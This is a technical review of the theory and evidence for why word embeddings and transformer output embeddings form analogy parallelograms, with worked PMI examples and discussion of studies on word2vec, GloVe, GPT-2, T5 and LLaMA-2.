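These findings are evidence against the theory that the mind represents each word as one fixed point. They do not show where word2vec puts its vectors, so they do not refute any of the three geometric claims about those vectors. Peterson and colleagues also acknowledge that a parallelogram model might work if a word's vector could change with context, as it does inside a language model.

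Liu and colleagues replicated Peterson and colleagues' finding that similarity to the third word predicts people's own completions better than the parallelogram does, but they questioned how much it matters. The comparison used the average rank that each rule gave to people's answers, and 1 percent of the answers accounted for half of the parallelogram's average. A rule misses an answer whether it ranks it 5,000th or 50,000th, but the second rank raises the average much more.

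Liu and colleagues tested what predicts people's ratings of analogy completions. In GloVe, parallel offsets predicted the ratings, but similarity to the third word did not. The correlation between the offsets' cosine and the ratings was weak, at 0.19, and weaker still in the internal vectors of four large language models. People seem to prefer analogies with more nearly parallel offsets, but the offsets explain only a small part of their judgements.

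### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* still lists the excluded words and the dependence on similarity among the test's known problems. Newer work has mostly looked for regularities that plain subtraction misses.

Feucht and colleagues examined the vectors that the language model Llama-2-7b computes for a word between its layers. On analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, the raw vectors gave 47 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 80 percent when they multiplied each vector by a matrix built from the parts of the model that copy word meanings from earlier text. Reducing the matrix to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions did not lower accuracy.

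This suggests a reply to critics of parallel offsets. The offsets may be much more regular in some directions than in others, with spelling and other irrelevant information adding differences elsewhere. But the experiment only counted nearest words within each task's list, so it does not show how close to parallel the offsets became.

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested for a looser regularity than the parallelogram. They looked for two matrices, one for each word in a pair, that map both words to the same point if and only if the relation holds. Equal offsets would meet this condition, as would many other arrangements. On an enlarged BATS, the error was zero for inflection and word formation in GloVe and the language models RoBERTa and ModernBERT. It was 0.45 to 0.47 for world knowledge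 and 0.81 to 0.92 for word meaning.

The zeros add little evidence for equal offsets. Each word-formation relation had about 125 related pairs, and two GloVe vectors side by side contain 600 numbers. That leaves enough freedom to fit every pair exactly, and random vectors arranged in one-to-one pairs would generally pass the same test. The study does support the familiar ranking of relations.

### The size of the typical miss

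The cosines that Fournier and colleagues measured also give a rough size for the residual ε. If both offsets have length L and the angle between them is θ, then

|ε| = L·√(2 − 2·cos θ).

The mean cosines for word2vec imply that for inflection, the residual is about 1.19 times as long as an offset. The ratio is about 1.27 for world knowledge, 1.30 for word formation and 1.39 for word meaning, and it would be 1.41 if the offsets were at right angles. Since the offsets are about as long as the word vectors, a typical residual is at least as long as a word vector.

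Adding the offset from one example pair to the start word usually gives a point farther from the answer than the start word itself, because the residual is longer than the offset. Averaging the offsets of many example pairs helps, but the average offset for an inflection still leaves a residual more than four-fifths as long as a typical offset.

The additive rule can still answer 69 percent of inflection questions because it only has to move the vector slightly in the right direction. Suppose *walk* has a few dozen close neighbours. *Walked* may be the only one that also lies partly in the direction of the past tense, and that is enough to make it the top answer once *walk* itself is excluded.

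*Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) derives an exact parallelogram for the vectors of four people who differ in whether they write and whether they are published. The derivation assumes that the vectors encode these facts exactly in as few dimensions as possible, so it does not cover trained embeddings, which are inexact.

In trained word vectors, offsets are most consistent for inflections such as plurals and past tenses, and less consistent for word formation. For world knowledge, the category that includes *king* and *queen*, the offsets of correct pairs are on average barely more parallel than those of shuffled pairs. That average covers ten different relations, from capitals to animal sounds, so *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* could fit a parallelogram much better or worse than it suggests.

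## Why word counts produce parallelograms

Skip-gram learns only from which words occur near each other, so any regular offsets between its vectors must come from those co-occurrences and from how training compresses them into a few hundred numbers per word.

### Co-occurrence and PMI

Two words co-occur when one appears within a few words of the other. Suppose a small text has these numbers of co-occurrences:

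| | *prince* | *princess* | *boy* | *girl* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 120 |
| *queen* | 30 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| *man* | 20 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| *woman* | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 480 |

*King* takes part in a quarter of the 480 co-occurrences, and so does *prince*. If the two words were unrelated, they would co-occur in a quarter of a quarter of the cases, or 30 times. The actual number is 60, which is twice as many. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

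PMI(w, x) = log [ p(w, x) / (p(w)·p(x)) ]

PMI(king, prince) is therefore log 2 = 0.693. A PMI of zero means that two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means that they co-occur less often. The whole table becomes:

| | *prince* | *princess* | *boy* | *girl* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | 0.693 | 0 | −0.405 | −1.099 |
| *queen* | 0 | 0.693 | −1.099 | −0.405 |
| *man* | −0.405 | −1.099 | 0.693 | 0 |
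| *woman* | −1.099 | −0.405 | 0 | 0.693 |

Each row is a vector for one word. The four rows already form an exact parallelogram, because king − man and queen − woman both equal (1.099, 1.099, −1.099, −1.099). Real counts are much less regular.

### What skip-gram computes from the counts

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg proved that skip-gram's vectors approximate a table of this kind. Skip-gram with negative sampling estimates the probability that two words are real neighbours by applying the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), to the dot product x of one word's input vector and the other word's output vector.

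Suppose the program draws k = 5 random words for every real neighbour. It then meets *king* and *prince* 60 times as a real pair and about 5·30 = 150 times as a random one. The loss is lowest when the estimated probability equals the true share of real pairs, 60/210 = 0.286. That requires a dot product of log(60/150) = −0.916, which is the PMI minus log 5 (0.693 − 1.609). In general, if c is the output vector of x, the best value is

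w·c = PMI(w, x) − log k

Factorising a large table means finding shorter vectors whose dot products reproduce it. Skip-gram factorises the PMI table implicitly, without computing the table itself.

The proof assumes that each dot product can take its best value without changing the others, which generally requires about as many dimensions as there are words. Levy and Goldberg used vectors with 100 to 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 5, skip-gram's objective was 39.3 percent away from its optimum at 100 dimensions and 7.1 percent away at 1,000. Having so few dimensions causes errors, and because every occurrence of a pair counts toward the loss, training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones.

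Pairs that never co-occur are also a problem because their PMI is log 0, or minus infinity. A common remedy is "positive PMI", which replaces every negative value with zero. Levy and Goldberg compressed a shifted version of this table with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest table of a given rank. The resulting vectors matched skip-gram's on word similarity tests but did worse on analogies. Two methods can therefore compress nearly the same information but differ in how well they preserve the offsets.

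### The ratio condition

The makers of GloVe proposed in 2014 that an analogy corresponds to a pattern in the text itself. For every context word x,

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman),

where p(x | king) is the probability that a word near *king* is x. In the table of counts, *prince* is twice as common near *king* as near *queen* (60 against 30), and also twice as common near *man* as near *woman* (20 against 10). In real text, as Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, explain, both ratios should be close to 1 for a neutral word like *food*, above 1 for *he* or *Henry*, and below 1 for *she* or *Elizabeth*.

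If the condition holds exactly, the parallelogram follows in a few steps. Logarithms turn the ratios into differences:

log p(x | king) − log p(x | queen) = log p(x | man) − log p(x | woman)

PMI(w, x) equals log p(x | w) − log p(x). Subtracting log p(x) from all four terms leaves the equation true, so it also holds for PMI:

PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = PMI(man, x) − PMI(woman, x)

Each PMI is a dot product with x's output vector c, plus log k. The four copies of log k cancel, which leaves

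(king − queen − man + woman)·c = 0.

The vector in brackets is the residual ε. Its dot product with every word's output vector is zero. If those output vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has this property, so ε = 0 and the parallelogram is exact. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) points out the converse, that an exact parallelogram implies an exact ratio condition when skip-gram reproduces the PMI table perfectly.

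This derivation doesn't explain why text should satisfy the ratio condition or how the parallelogram survives compression. The second question is harder than it looks. Arora and colleagues found that vectors trained to reproduce PMI missed it by 17 percent on average. Checking a candidate answer to an analogy involves six dot products, each with its own error, and the best answer usually beats the second-best by less than the error. Errors this large could make analogies fail completely.

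### A random walk through topics

Arora and colleagues explain the parallelograms with a model of how text is generated. A hidden vector h represents the current topic and drifts slowly as the text goes on. At each step, the probability of a word with vector w is proportional to exp(h·w). This is the softmax formula of a language model, with the topic vector in place of the hidden state. Two words co-occur often if their vectors point towards the same topics.

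The main assumption is that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. The sum in the softmax is then almost the same for every topic, and the model treats it as a constant Z. Averaging over all topics gives, for vectors with D numbers,

log p(w) ≈ |w|²/2D − log Z

log p(w, x) ≈ |w + x|²/2D − 2·log Z

Since |w + x|² = |w|² + |x|² + 2·w·x, subtracting log p(w) and log p(x) from log p(w, x) leaves

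PMI(w, x) ≈ w·x/D.

This extends Levy and Goldberg's result to vectors with few dimensions, although the approximation is rough.

The same even spread reduces the effect of noise. Arora and colleagues assume that the ratio condition holds up to noise, which may be large for any single context word. Each context word gives one noisy equation for the offset king − queen, so their vocabulary gives 68,430 equations for perhaps 300 unknowns, and most of the noise averages out. The relative error is proportional to √(D/n), where D is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words. Here that reduces the error by a factor of about 15, ignoring constants. Fewer dimensions mean less noise, which would explain why compressed vectors often solve analogies better than full tables of counts.

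Some of the model's predictions hold on Wikipedia. For 1,000 random topics, the sum in the softmax was mostly within 10 percent of its average. The model also implies that frequent words have longer vectors, and the squared length of a word's vector correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

It is doubtful that the vectors are spread evenly. An eigenvalue measures how strongly a symmetric table varies along one of its independent directions. Korchinski and colleagues point out that evenly spread vectors would give the PMI table D equal eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues from Wikipedia vary widely. The argument about noise, however, requires only that no direction be far weaker than the average. In Arora and colleagues' vectors, the weakest direction was about a third as strong as the average, and in CBOW's it was about a tenth as strong.

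### Distances between word vectors

Ethayarajh and colleagues start from geometry. The opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so they look for the statistic that determines how far apart two word vectors are. It is the "co-occurrence shifted PMI":

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

The derivation expands |king − queen|² as king·king + queen·queen − 2·king·queen and replaces each dot product with a PMI. It assumes that skip-gram reproduces the PMI table exactly, that each word's output vector is its input vector times a fixed number, and that every word has the same chance of appearing near another copy of itself. The squared distance between two words is then a constant minus their csPMI, up to scale.

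For a parallelogram, csPMI(king, queen) must therefore equal csPMI(man, woman), and csPMI(king, man) must equal csPMI(queen, woman). Ethayarajh and colleagues also require the four points to lie in one plane, and conclude that they then form a parallelogram. These conditions are not quite enough. The points king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 1), man = (2, 1) and woman = (3, 0) meet all of them, but king + woman is (3, 0) and queen + man is (3, 2), and in a parallelogram these sums would be equal. The proof from the ratio condition does not have this gap.

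If every pair in a relation had the same offset, every pair would also have the same csPMI. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much it varied for the 14 relations in the Google set. These are five of them:

| Relation | Median co-occurrences per pair | Variance of csPMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known capitals | 3,436.5 | 0.345 | 95.4% |
| Plurals of nouns | 342.5 | 0.590 | 87.7% |
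| Past tenses | 444 | 1.022 | 65.1% |
| Male–female pairs | 1,855 | 2.897 | 83.6% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.008 | 9.2% |

Across all 14, the correlation between csPMI variance and accuracy was −0.70, which supports the theorem only weakly. A country and its currency typically co-occur 19 times in all of Wikipedia, so their csPMI would vary by chance and skip-gram would learn their vectors poorly, whether or not the theorem was right. Male–female pairs also have almost three times the csPMI variance of past-tense pairs, yet their accuracy is higher.

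### Paraphrases

*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) proposes an interpretation of the ratio condition in terms of paraphrases. The word *king* paraphrases the set {*man*, *royal*} if the words around *king* are distributed like the words in places where *man* and *royal* both appear. The analogy corresponds to a paraphrase between two pairs, so the words in places where *king* and *woman* both appear should be distributed like the words in places where *queen* and *man* both appear.

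Suppose that *king* and *woman* occur independently of each other, both in the text as a whole and near any given word x. The rules of probability then give

log [ p(x | king, woman) / p(x) ] = PMI(king, x) + PMI(woman, x).

The same holds for *queen* and *man*. If the two pairs have the same surrounding words, the left-hand sides are equal, so the sums of PMI are also equal, and this equality is the parallelogram.

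Real words are not independent, which leaves a residual, and this account usefully identifies exactly what makes it up. One part is the paraphrase error, the difference between the words that appear around the two pairs. The rest is the dependence between the words within each pair. The two pairs are on opposite sides of the equation, so their dependence cancels if it is similar. Allen and Hospedales illustrate this with one plot of *man*, *king*, *woman* and *queen*, in which the total error was smallest for *queen*.

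Their proof applies to the full PMI table. For compressed vectors, they assume that compression preserves sums of rows, which is true of a least-squares fit but unproven for word2vec. They also need the probability of three words appearing together, such as *king*, *woman* and x, and for most choices of x even a large text contains no examples. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects the account because the paraphrases it requires do not hold in practice.

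| Account | Assumptions about text | Assumptions about vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk (Arora and colleagues) | Topics drift slowly; the ratio condition holds up to noise | Spread evenly in all directions |
| csPMI (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | All words are equally likely to appear near themselves | Reproduce PMI exactly; input and output vectors differ only in scale |
| Paraphrase (Allen and Hospedales) | The two diagonal pairs have the same surrounding words and similar dependence | Compression preserves sums |

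The training method seems to matter less. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, 2023) showed that a simple loss that contrasts co-occurring words with other words is enough to make offsets parallel. But this method also relies on co-occurrence statistics. None of these accounts explains why the words that appear near *king* and *queen* differ in the same way as those near *man* and *woman*.

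### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the ratio condition by assuming that a word's meaning can be described by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, each of which affects co-occurrence independently of the others. Yes is written as +1 and no as −1. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common, and the attribute multiplies the chance rate of co-occurrence by 1 + s if two words share its value and by 1 − s if they do not. Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the attribute's strength.

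The table of counts at the start follows this model, with s = 1/2 for royal and s = 1/3 for female. *Prince*, *princess*, *boy* and *girl* have the same attributes as *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*, respectively.

| Pair | Royal | Female | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *king*, *prince* | same: 3/2 | same: 4/3 | 2 |
| *king*, *princess* | same: 3/2 | different: 2/3 | 1 |
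| *king*, *boy* | different: 1/2 | same: 4/3 | 2/3 |
| *king*, *girl* | different: 1/2 | different: 2/3 | 1/3 |

The ratio condition now holds. *King* and *queen* have the same value for royal, so the factor for royal cancels from p(x | king)/p(x | queen), leaving only the factor for female. The same factor remains in p(x | man)/p(x | woman), so the two ratios are equal.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of the royal factor is 0.405 when two words match and −0.693 when they differ, or −0.144 plus or minus 0.549. For female it is −0.059 plus or minus 0.347. If one word has the attributes r (royal) and f (female) and the other has r′ and f′, then

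PMI = −0.203 + 0.549·r·r′ + 0.347·f·f′.

For any fixed context word, r′ and f′ are constants, so the PMI is an affine function of r and f, meaning a constant plus a multiple of each. Any affine dependence among the words' attributes therefore also holds among their rows of PMI. Here are the attributes of the four words, with two-number vectors that reproduce the PMI table apart from the constant −0.203:

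| Word | r | f | Vector (0.741·r, 0.589·f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | +1 | −1 | (0.741, −0.589) |
| *woman* | −1 | +1 | (−0.741, 0.589) |
| *queen* | +1 | +1 | (0.741, 0.589) |
| *man* | −1 | −1 | (−0.741, −0.589) |

The vectors for *king* and *woman* add up to (0, 0), and so do those for *queen* and *man*, so the parallelogram is exact however strong or weak the two attributes are. In this version it is also a rectangle, with diagonally opposite words 1.89 apart and adjacent words 1.48 or 1.18 apart. If royal words are rarer than others, the formula gains terms in r and r′ alone but is still affine.

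### Why the logarithm matters

Without the logarithm, the parallelogram depends on how many dimensions the vectors have. The co-occurrence ratio in the example is

(1 + r·r′/2)·(1 + f·f′/3) = 1 + r·r′/2 + f·f′/3 + r·r′·f·f′/6.

The last term contains the product r·f, which is not an affine function of r and f. The vectors (1, 0.707·r, 0.577·f, 0.408·r·f) reproduce the ratios exactly. Compression keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues, which here are the first entries.

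| Dimensions kept | New information | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All four words coincide |
| 2 | Royal | *King* coincides with *queen*, and *man* with *woman* |
| 3 | Female | Exact parallelogram |
| 4 | The product of royal and female | Offsets king − man and queen − woman are 60° apart |

Adding the fourth dimension makes the fit to the ratios exact but breaks the parallelogram. PMI has no product term, so adding dimensions when fitting PMI doesn't break the parallelogram.

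Korchinski and colleagues found the same difference in Wikipedia when they built vectors for 10,000 words directly from the counts and tested them on the Google analogy set. Vectors built from the logarithms of the ratios were more accurate than vectors built from the raw ratios, and the accuracy of the logarithm vectors levelled off as the number of dimensions grew. In simulations with eight attributes, the logarithms gave 100 percent accuracy with eight or more dimensions. The raw ratios did well only when the attributes were almost equally strong and the vectors included complete groups of directions.

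### Noise, missing words and missing pairs

Real co-occurrence has many causes beyond any short list of attributes. In the model, the parallelogram persists despite them because an attribute affects every row and column of the table in a coordinated way, while noise does not. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words n, but the largest eigenvalue of random noise grows only with √n. For 10,000 words, an attribute as strong as female in the example would have an eigenvalue of about 3,500. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every cell would have a largest eigenvalue of only about 200, even though that noise is far larger than the attribute's effect of 0.347.

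The vocabulary doesn't need to contain every combination of attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85 percent of the words, which removed about 98 percent of the co-occurrence table, and added some noise. Analogies still worked well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. With very many dimensions, the vectors also start to encode the noise, and accuracy falls.

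Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported in 2020 that analogies still work even when the word pairs that exemplify the relation, such as *king* and *queen* or *actor* and *actress*, never appear together in the training text. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on their Wikipedia table by setting the entries for each relation's pairs to zero, and accuracy hardly fell.

Their model explains this result. Each word has only one partner for a given attribute, so the deletion changes about n of the table's n² entries. The information that *queen* is female comes from its co-occurrence with *she*, *dress* and thousands of other words. This is hard to reconcile with the csPMI account, in which the distance between *king* and *queen* depends directly on how often those two words co-occur. The account's theorem requires vectors that reproduce every entry of the table, but compressed vectors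 seem not to reflect the entries most important to the account.

Korchinski and colleagues list some simplifications in their model. It ignores that a word like *bank* has several meanings, each with its own attributes, and that some attributes form hierarchies. It also assumes that attributes are independent, which is probably the most important simplification for the parallelogram. If royalty changes how strongly gender affects a word's neighbours, PMI contains a product term again and the parallelogram is no longer exact. The tests on Wikipedia support the idea that attributes leave strong, shared directions in the vectors, but Fournier and colleagues' cosines for word2vec suggest that real text is far from the exact model.

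### The order in which training learns directions

The attribute model describes the best compressed vectors, but not how training finds them. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied this with a simplified version of word2vec's loss that they could solve mathematically. The simplified training factorises a slightly different table. If two words co-occur R times as often as chance predicts, its entry is

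2·(R − 1)/(R + 1)

instead of log R. The two are close when R is near 1. For the example's ratios of 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the new entries are 0.667, 0, −0.4 and −1, and the logarithms are 0.693, 0, −0.405 and −1.099. For pairs that never co-occur, the new entry is −2 instead of minus infinity.

When training starts from very small vectors, it learns the table's directions one after another, beginning with the one with the largest eigenvalue. A direction with half the eigenvalue takes roughly twice as long to learn. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2.07 for royal, 1.27 for female and 0.07 for their product. Training would separate royal words from common ones first, then female from male, and would learn the harmful product term much later, if at all.

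On 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the first directions corresponded to broad topics. The words closest to the first direction were names typical of biographies, such as *jones*, *scott* and *frank*. The second direction corresponded to government and the third to geography. By the hundredth, the nearest words no longer had an obvious theme.

The new table also answers a question that Levy and Goldberg had left open, namely which compressed version of the PMI table word2vec learns. Karkada and colleagues compared several kinds of vectors with 200 numbers per word and a vocabulary of 10,000 words:

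| Source of the vectors | Google set |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training on the simplified loss | 65.1% |
| SVD of the new table | 66.3% |
| SVD of positive PMI | 50.6% |
| SVD of PMI | 8.4% |

Plain PMI does badly because SVD uses most of its capacity to fit the huge negative values of word pairs that almost never co-occur. Korchinski and colleagues probably avoided this problem because they added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, which limits how negative a value can be.

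Karkada and colleagues also found that the offsets for about 30 word pairs in each of several relations behaved like a shared step plus random noise. The few strongest directions contained most of the shared step, while the noise was spread over many more. As training added directions, the shared step first grew relative to the noise and then shrank. A model with fewer dimensions stops earlier in the same sequence, so the result also applies to vectors of different sizes.

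Larger vectors can have larger residuals and still score as well as smaller ones on the standard test. In the analogy "France is to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo", extra dimensions move the target further from *Tokyo* but also further from the other words, so *Tokyo* is still the nearest.

### Circles instead of parallelograms

Gender and number can be treated as yes-or-no attributes, but the time of year cannot. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) extends the theory to attributes with a continuous scale. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. The paper proves that this symmetry places the months on a closed loop. The loop is a circle in its two strongest dimensions, and weaker dimensions add ripples. For historical years, which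 do not repeat, the same reasoning gives an open curve. The predicted shapes matched both trained word vectors and the internal vectors of large language models.

Equal steps around a circle do not have equal offsets. The step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so the additive rule should do badly on this analogy, even though it seems perfectly regular. The circle also contains parallelograms that nobody would call analogies. In its two dimensions, January + July = April + October, because the months in each pair are directly opposite each other across the centre. The equality is no longer exact when the weaker dimensions are included.

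The circle, like the parallelogram, does not depend on how often the words appear together. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that named two months, the months still formed a circle in vectors of moderate size. Many other words vary with the seasons, and they are enough to determine each month's position on the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other kinds of symmetry in word statistics and derives the circle as a special case.

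## Parallelograms in the output embeddings of transformer models

Word counts largely determine skip-gram's vectors, but a transformer's output embeddings depend on hidden states that change with every text. If these embeddings also form parallelograms, it must be because of how training fits them to the hidden states.

### How training moves an output embedding

As Press and Wolf showed, each training step moves the next token's output embedding towards the hidden state and all others away from it. Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, add up these steps over N positions in the training text. The total change in a token's output embedding is proportional to

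(1/N) · [(sum of h where the token comes next) − (sum of P(token)·h over all positions)]

Suppose a toy model has four hidden states, each for an equally common kind of text:

| The text calls for | Hidden state h | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| A female monarch | (1, 1) | *queen* |
| A male monarch | (1, −1) | *king* |
| An ordinary woman | (−1, 1) | *woman* |
| An ordinary man | (−1, −1) | *man* |

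If all output embeddings start at zero, every token has a probability of 1/4. The four hidden states cancel in the second sum, so each embedding moves towards its own hidden state, and king + woman = queen + man holds from the first step. But the example assumes that the hidden states already form a parallelogram, so it shows only that the output embeddings would copy it.

Chang and McCallum argue that real text has the required pattern. A context that favours *queen* over *king* should also favour *woman* over *man*, to a similar degree. This is the ratio condition again, with whole texts in place of single neighbouring words. It is easy to check because the dot product of the hidden state and the residual ε depends only on the four probabilities:

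h·ε = log [P(king)·P(woman) / (P(queen)·P(man))]

An exact parallelogram makes h·ε zero in every context. Whole texts can violate this condition badly, such as a report of a chess game, where the choice between *king* and *queen* has nothing to do with gender. The jester's sentence also violates it. If the right probabilities there are 0.48 each for *king* and *woman* and 0.02 each for *queen* and *man*, h·ε should be 6.4.

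The probabilities that Chang and McCallum show for GPT-2 (0.70, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.02) give an h·ε of 2.5. GPT-2's four output embeddings therefore do not form an exact parallelogram, but this value is well below what the sentence requires. Training on sentences like the jester's also pushes the embeddings away from a parallelogram, but such sentences are probably too rare to have much effect.

Word statistics still shape the embeddings of transformers. Yao and Xu trained models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on parts of the Pile, a large text collection. They found that tokens with similar statistics, such as which tokens tend to appear before a given next token, had similar embeddings. This is evidence about pairs of tokens, but a parallelogram depends on how two pairs are related.

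### Parallel offsets without the ratio condition

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect parallel offsets even where the ratio condition fails. In its model, each word is a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not whether it is female.

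One theorem by Jiang and colleagues resembles the older ones for word2vec. If the odds of female to male are the same in every text that leaves gender open, the offsets are parallel, at least in the directions those texts use. This would require rulers to be female as often as passers-by. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such a condition is too strict for real language.

Another theorem concerns texts that determine the gender of the next word. After "She is the", *king* and *man* should have almost no chance of coming next. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the difference between the logits of the female and male words. Let f be the hidden state of this text and m the hidden state of a text that should be followed by a male word. The offsets queen − king and woman − man must both have a large positive dot product with f and a large negative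 one with m. Each training step adds some of f to both offsets and subtracts some of m. Whatever their starting values, the offsets end up pointing in the direction that best separates f from m, and the cosine between them approaches 1.

The proof uses a simplified loss and fixed hidden states, and the cosine reaches 1 only in the limit of infinite training. Jiang and colleagues therefore also trained small models on simulated data with three to seven concepts. The concepts depended on one another in random ways, so the data did not guarantee the ratio condition. Output offsets for the same concept still had average cosines of 0.972 to 0.997. These simulations had at most 128 words and as many dimensions as concepts, a much easier setting than language. Further simulations with fewer dimensions, or with some words and contexts missing, still gave reasonably parallel offsets.

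Parallel offsets restrict a model's outputs even if their lengths differ. If queen − king = 2·(woman − man), then

queen − king − 2·woman + 2·man = 0.

The weights add up to zero, so this is also an affine dependence. Any hidden state that makes *woman* more likely than *man* also makes *queen* more likely than *king*. The jester's sentence requires *woman* to be more likely than *man* but *king* to be more likely than *queen*, which no hidden state can produce.

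### Measured dependence in GPT and T5 models

Chang and McCallum measured how close real output embeddings are to being linearly dependent. For each set of words, they computed the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the words' embeddings. This eigenvalue is zero if the embeddings are linearly dependent and small if they nearly are. Because embedding lengths differ between models, the researchers divided the average eigenvalue for each kind of set by the average for 1,000 random sets of the same size.

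They tested three kinds of sets: four-word analogies from the Google set, words with their nearest neighbours, and stop words (very common words like *the* and *of*) with their nearest neighbours. For the nearest neighbours, they left out the rarer half of the vocabulary, because some rare tokens had received so little training that their embeddings were almost identical. They also left out tokens that do not begin with a space, which are mostly fragments of words.

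| Model | Parameters | Numbers per embedding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.1 billion | 768 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1,600 |
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | 4,096 |
| T5 Small | 0.06 billion | 512 |
| T5 11B | 11 billion | 1,024 |

In all five models, analogy words and similar words were closer to linear dependence than random words were, and the difference grew with the size of the set. Chang and McCallum describe the ratios comparing these words with random words as "below 0", which makes sense only on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no difference.

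Larger models did not consistently have more independent embeddings, even though they have more dimensions. GPT-J-6B had a higher ratio than GPT-2 Small for analogy words, meaning less dependence, but a lower one for similar words. T5 11B had lower ratios than T5 Small. For stop words, the ratios were about the same across all the models. Chang and McCallum had no explanation for these results and left open whether the limit affects larger models less.

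A low ratio is weak evidence for parallelograms, because similarity alone can lower the ratio. Suppose four embeddings have length 1 and every two of them have the same cosine c. The smallest eigenvalue of their matrix of dot products is then 1 − c. If c is 0.6 for the analogy words and 0.2 for random words, the ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. But the offsets king − man and queen − woman are then at right angles, so the four words are far from forming a parallelogram. The low ratios for words that are merely similar suggest that similarity also lowers the ratio in practice. The measure also counts linear dependences that are not affine, which do not restrict the probabilities.

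Fournier and colleagues compared true word pairs with shuffled ones, which avoids the problem of similarity. They found low consistency scores for GPT-2. These scores apply to its output embeddings because GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so its offsets seem to be less regular than word2vec's.

### Concept directions in LLaMA-2

The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept, such as gender or language, as a direction in its vector space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formalizes this for output embeddings. A concept has a direction if, for every pair of words that differ only in that concept, the offset between their embeddings is a positive multiple of the same vector. For gender, the offsets from *king* to *queen* and from *man* to *woman* must be parallel but can differ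 in length.

In "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models", Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Twenty-two came from BATS, four were pairs of languages, such as English and French, and the last was word frequency, with pairs like *bad* and *terrible*. For each word pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the pair's own offset extended in that direction. They compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. The true pairs were clearly more aligned than the random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts.

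This is better evidence for parallel offsets than the eigenvalues, because the tested pair was left out and so couldn't match itself. However, the random pairs came from the whole vocabulary, so clusters of countries and capitals could also produce this result. Shuffling the true pairs, as Fournier and colleagues did, would have been a stricter comparison.

Park and colleagues also changed hidden states. For the text "Long live the", the most likely next tokens were *king*, *King*, *Queen* and *queen*, in that order. When they added a vector computed from the male–female direction to the hidden state, at the highest strength, the top five became *queen*, *Queen*, *lady*, *woman* and *women*. Adding this one vector raised both the female word for a monarch and the words for ordinary women, as expected if the offsets are parallel, but offsets that share only part of their direction could also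 have this effect.

In another test, the same push raised *queen* relative to *king* but left the ratio of *King* to *king* unchanged. The words *king*, *queen*, *King* and *Queen* would form a parallelogram of gender and capitalisation if the ratio of *Queen* to *King* always matched that of *queen* to *king*, which this experiment did not test.

Jiang and colleagues used the same 27 concepts with LLaMA-2. Offsets for the same concept were noticeably aligned, while those for different concepts were nearly at right angles. They also averaged the change in the hidden state between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences. Of the 27 concepts, this average change was most similar to the output offsets for closely related languages. The cosines were lower than in the simulations, as expected for a real language.

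### Why the angles depend on a choice

Park and colleagues did not use the ordinary dot product to compare offsets, because training does not determine the angles between them. For example, the offsets (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Multiplying the first number of every output embedding by 3 and dividing the first number of every hidden state by 3 leaves all logits the same, so the model's predictions don't change. But the offsets become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Any invertible linear map of the output embeddings also preserves the predictions, as long as the hidden states undergo the matching inverse change.

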